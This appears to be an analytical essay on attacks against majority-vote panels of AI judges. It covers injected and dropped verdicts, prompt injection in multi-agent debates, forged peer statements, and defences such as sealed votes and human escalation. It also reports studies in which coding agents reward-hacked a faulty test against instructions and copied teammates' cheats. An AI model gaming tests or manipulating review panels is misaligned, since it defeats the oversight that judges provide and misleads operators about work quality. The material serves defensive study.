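Five of the nine judges already provide 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four add little information. They still make the panel harder to attack, because an attacker needs ten injected accepts to overturn a unanimous rejection by nine judges and only six to overturn one by five. An operator who cares only about accuracy might shrink the panel and make this attack easier.

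### Fewer close votes

Correlated judges tend to agree, so their votes should be more lopsided, and a few dropped or injected votes should decide fewer cases. A simple model can make this inference more precise. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models a correlated panel by drawing a probability for each item from a beta distribution and letting every judge vote independently with that probability. The votes are more correlated when the probability varies more between items.

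Suppose nine judges review submissions that deserve rejection, and each wrongly accepts 40% of them. The table compares the earlier figures for independent judges with those for judges whose votes have a correlation of 0.391.

| Rejections the attacker can drop | Accepted, independent judges | Accepted, correlated judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 38% |
| 2 | 52% | 46% |
| 4 | 77% | 56% |

When judges' votes are correlated, an attacker who drops two verdicts gains less than 9 percentage points, instead of 25. But correlation also lets more bad submissions through when nobody attacks, so the operator has little reason to want it.

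We can check this against the actual votes on MNLI, because the entropy values in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* show how the nine votes split on each pair.

| Lead of the top answer over the next | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 vote | 139 |
| 2 or 3 votes | 173 |
| 4 to 6 votes | 191 |
| 7 votes | 178 |
| 9 votes (unanimous) | 319 |

The votes were certainly lopsided. Independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been unanimous on about 3% of the pairs, not 32%.

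The evidence about small attacks is weaker. Dropping or injecting two votes could have made a different answer win on 139 pairs, or 14%. With independent judges, the figure would be about 15% if the wrong votes were divided evenly between the two wrong answers, and 29% if they all went to one. For an attack with four votes, the actual figure is 31%, and the corresponding figures for independent judges are 40% and 60%. Correlation seems to protect against medium-sized attacks, but we can't tell how much it helps against the smallest ones from this test, which has only three possible answers.

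When the judges split 5–4, the majority was right only 47% of the time, so an operator loses little by sending such cases to a person.

### Why agreement proves less

Correlated votes help an attacker when the operator treats agreement as proof. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), panels of AI judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Panels that used different models or different prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real results. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies judges that overlook the same factual errors. Its method checks a claim against sources when the risk of a false consensus is high.

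Bara cites a 2004 model by Dietrich and List in which all the jurors rely on the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, a larger jury doesn't help, however competent its members are, because none of them has the information needed to correct it. Judges who all read the same submission are in a similar position.

A shared weakness can also make a panel easier to fool with text hidden in the submission. A text with a 30% chance of swaying each of nine judges has a 10% chance of swaying a majority if the judges are independent, and a 26% chance in the beta model with a correlation of 0.391. The 26% figure assumes that judges are as alike in what fools them as in their ordinary errors, which may not be true.

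An attacker can change a panel's result by choosing which honest judges vote. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models. Each family favoured answers from its own models, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Replacing a balanced panel with a different mix of families changed 18.5% of the results. Swapping the order of the two answers also reversed 55% of verdicts.

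### When judges can read earlier verdicts

The nine judges in the correlation study never saw each other's answers. If judges can read earlier verdicts, an injected evaluator may also change how later judges vote.

The attacker's guarantees on a majority panel still hold when judges' votes depend on each other, because they cover the case where every remaining judge votes against the attacker. Such dependence therefore matters mainly to an attacker who has no guarantee. The guarantees fail only if judges can revise votes they have already cast, as they can in a debate.

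Cui and Du (2025), in *MAD-SPEAR*, attacked debates in which four agents solve a problem, read each other's solutions and revise their own. They planted instructions in the material that one agent read. That agent then argued for a wrong answer, and its message contained solutions from two invented agents that agreed with it. After three rounds, accuracy fell from 100% to 27% on one set of arithmetic problems, and from 87% to 47% on questions about logical fallacies. The attack was still very effective when the researchers compromised one of six agents.

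These figures probably overstate the effect of influence. The compromised agent used DeepSeek-R1, the stronger of the two models in the debate, so the other agents also lost its help. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each test had very few questions. In a debate among identical Qwen1.5-32B agents, accuracy fell less, from 94% to 78%.

Fictitious peers can sway a whole panel of AI judges. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six small open models whether texts were unsafe, then asked again after showing them a message from six fictitious peers. When the peers abstained, a majority vote of the models wrongly flagged 43% of harmless texts. When all six peers called the harmless texts unsafe, the average judge flagged 87.5% of them, and the majority vote flagged them all. A single wrong peer made judges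 about 12 percentage points more likely to abandon a correct "safe" verdict.

The judges followed 75% of pushes toward "unsafe" but only 17% of pushes toward "safe". If review panels behave the same way, an injected evaluator could more easily get a good submission rejected than a bad one accepted.

In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) had three models debate each question for three rounds, with one or two of them secretly instructed to argue for a plausible wrong answer. The table shows how often a plain majority vote was right, and how often a single hostile judge persuaded an honest one.

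| Questions | No hostile judge | One of three | Two of three | Honest judges won over by one hostile judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claims | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% | 10.9% |
| Medical research (yes, no or maybe) | 61.9% | 44.2% | 20.9% | 18.6% |
| Exam questions with four answers | 77.0% | 67.1% | 43.3% | 2.9% |

Some honest judges may have changed their minds because the question was hard, so the numbers in the last column are probably a little too high as a measure of persuasion.

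### What an injected verdict is worth

Let m again be the margin against the attacker if the honest judges voted alone. The attacker injects x accepts, and each wins over g rejecting judges on average. Every judge won over moves the margin by two, so the attacker can expect to succeed when

x(1 + 2g) > m.

If g is zero, this gives the usual number of injected evaluators, m + 1, which is four when the vote is 3–6. If each injected evaluator also persuades one judge to switch sides, two are enough.

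The table shows how likely an attack is to work, which an average doesn't show. In this attack, one injected evaluator votes first on the 3–6 panel and succeeds if it wins over at least two of the six judges who would have rejected. The probabilities are based on the rates from the debates and the assumption that each judge decides independently.

| Chance of winning over each judge | Average change in the margin | Chance that one injected evaluator is enough |
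|---|---|---|
| 0% (nobody sees its verdict) | 1 | 0% |
| 2.9% | 1.3 | 1% |
| 10.9% | 2.3 | 13% |
| 18.6% | 3.2 | 31% |

This is only a rough guide, because on a real panel honest rejections would also influence the judges who would have accepted. The hostile judge in the debates also had three rounds to persuade its colleagues, whereas an evaluator in a queue may get only one message.

Early votes also matter more when judges can see earlier verdicts. An attacker who deletes a rejection before other judges read it removes both the vote and its influence on them, while deleting it later removes only the vote.

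Dependence between votes doesn't make the attack much harder to compute. If later judges see only the running count, the table for anonymous rules still works, because each entry already includes that count and the chance of the next verdict can depend on it. If they see the full sequence, nine judges can produce at most 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences of accepts, rejects and missing verdicts. Predicting how judges will react to written arguments is harder, but an attacker can test arguments on copies of the models.

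### Rejected work that others can still read

A pipeline can leave a contribution uncounted but still let other agents read it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents were instructed not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected.

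Among agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. One cheat was usually enough:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

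Luna's 44% without a cheat is high mainly because these agents knew the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A panel that excludes a suspicious evaluator's vote should also hide that evaluator's reasons from the other judges.

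Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. On a second problem, none of the other agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

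Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. In one team experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one unlabelled example of cheating. Only 12 did if an honest agent had posted a warning, and only two did after a second warning. Once the record showed that the cheating had been accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

These agents were solving problems rather than judging them. They got a working method from a cheat as well as a sign of approval, whereas a judge who reads "accept" gets only the sign of approval. The percentages may therefore be lower for review panels.

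### Sealed verdicts or deliberation

An operator can prevent judges from influencing each other by collecting every verdict before any judge sees another. This restores the control model's assumption that one voter doesn't change another's ballot, though it does nothing about shared errors. The operator gives up whatever the judges would have learned from each other, which in these tests was little:

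| Study | Without an attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Stan and Napoletano | Later rounds corrected 315 of 6,900 decisions and spoiled 259 | First-round votes were more accurate than the full debate in 11 of 12 comparisons |
| *SLMJury* | Every debate was less accurate than its strongest member alone, by at least 0.7 points | Not tested |

Under attack, accuracy fell most on true-or-false claims with two hostile judges out of three. Stan and Napoletano used a rule that learns from labelled examples how reliable each judge is, and counts a persistently wrong judge's vote as evidence against the answer that judge chose. With this rule, accuracy fell from 93% using only the first votes to 74% after the full debate.

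Deliberation may be more useful for other tasks. Its net benefit in the same study was largest on exam questions with four possible answers, where it corrected 82 wrong decisions and made 51 correct ones wrong. *SLMJury* tested only one debate method, on answers that were either correct or incorrect, and notes that debate can help with open-ended evaluation.

Sealed first votes can also make later discussion safer. Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, showed seven judges a statement presented as another judge's, then asked them to choose the better of two answers about an image. On the larger of two datasets, genuine statements raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Forged ones overturned 35% of the verdicts that had been correct.

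Shu then compared each statement with the blind answers of the other judges and discarded it if it contradicted the majority. This blocked 84.9% of the forged statements and only 4.9% of the genuine, correct ones. It reduced the net accuracy lost to forgeries from 20.3 points to 0.5. The check is weakest where judges share a mistake, because it then lets through false statements that match the mistake and discards true ones that contradict it.

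A simpler precaution is to record the sealed verdicts, let the judges discuss the case, and send the case to a person if the discussion changes the result. In Stan and Napoletano's true-or-false tests without an attacker, this rule would have sent 353 of 4,500 decisions (8%) to a person. An injected evaluator could then use persuasion to force a human review but not to get a submission accepted. To win the sealed vote as well, the attacker would again need m + 1 evaluators.
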